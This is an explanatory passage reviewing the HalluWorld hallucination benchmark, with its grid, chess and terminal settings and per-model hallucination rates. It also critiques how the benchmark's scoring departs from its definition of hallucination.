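*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from the definition. It uses settings whose complete state a computer can access, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

| Setting | Reference world | What the model sees | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A simulated map with rooms, objects, fire and floods | A list of objects, a map drawn in text characters, or both with earlier observations | 839 |
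| Chess | A position reached by playing random legal moves from a real puzzle | The board or, for memory questions, only the moves | 350 |
| Terminal | The files and processes on a Linux computer | A long record of commands and their output | 529 |

The researchers could change one component at a time. In some grid levels, for example, a notice board contradicts what the model has observed, and the conflict policy gives priority to the observation. In one version of the chess test, they added a standard text description of the position with two pieces swapped. This raised the hallucination rate of GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, from 0.3% to 4.0%.

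The table gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rates by type of question, without the misleading chess description.

| What the question requires | Grid | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading something directly visible | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering or tracking earlier information | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognising that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | Not tested | 23.1% |
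| Combining several kinds of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that leading models have nearly solved questions about visible information but still struggle to predict consequences. GPT-5.5, however, struggles to predict consequences only in the grid. Its ability to recognise insufficient evidence varies just as much, from almost perfect in the grid to wrong nearly a quarter of the time in the terminal. Other models' overall hallucination rates also depended on the setting. Kimi K2.6's was 9.3% in the grid but 56.5% in the terminal, the highest of the 13 models tested there. A hallucination rate from one reference world is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even when the definition is the same.

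Accurate written information could make a model hallucinate more. In one grid level, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 42.0% of questions when a notice board correctly described the rules, compared with 28.4% without the board.

Letting models reason before answering had mixed effects. In the grid, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate on visible information from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its rate on causes and effects from 20.1% to 25.2%. In chess, it lowered GPT-5.5's overall rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the test conditions, since models that reasoned could use up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning, while the others generally had only 256 for their whole answer.

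The labels rely less on human judgement than those of most benchmarks, but the terminal questions depend partly on model judgement, because GPT-5.4 wrote them and rated whether each had a clear answer.

The scoring also departs from the definition it is meant to apply. Liu and colleagues write in their earlier paper that not every wrong answer is a hallucination, but in the terminal test every wrong answer counts as one, whether the error is an invented file or a failure to work out a consequence. The hallucination rate is therefore 100% minus accuracy. GPT-5.5, for example, has an accuracy of 94.1% and a hallucination rate of 5.9%.

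The definition and the benchmark can also disagree on questions with insufficient evidence. Suppose the terminal record doesn't show whether a file exists, and the model guesses that it does. If the file is on the computer, the claim is true in the reference world, so by the definition the model has not hallucinated. The benchmark still counts the guess as a hallucination, because the correct answer is "cannot determine". Liu and colleagues could reply that a definite answer also implies, falsely, that the evidence is sufficient. But the same reasoning would apply when a summariser adds a correct year that the article never mentions, so the unsupported "2016" would again be a hallucination.
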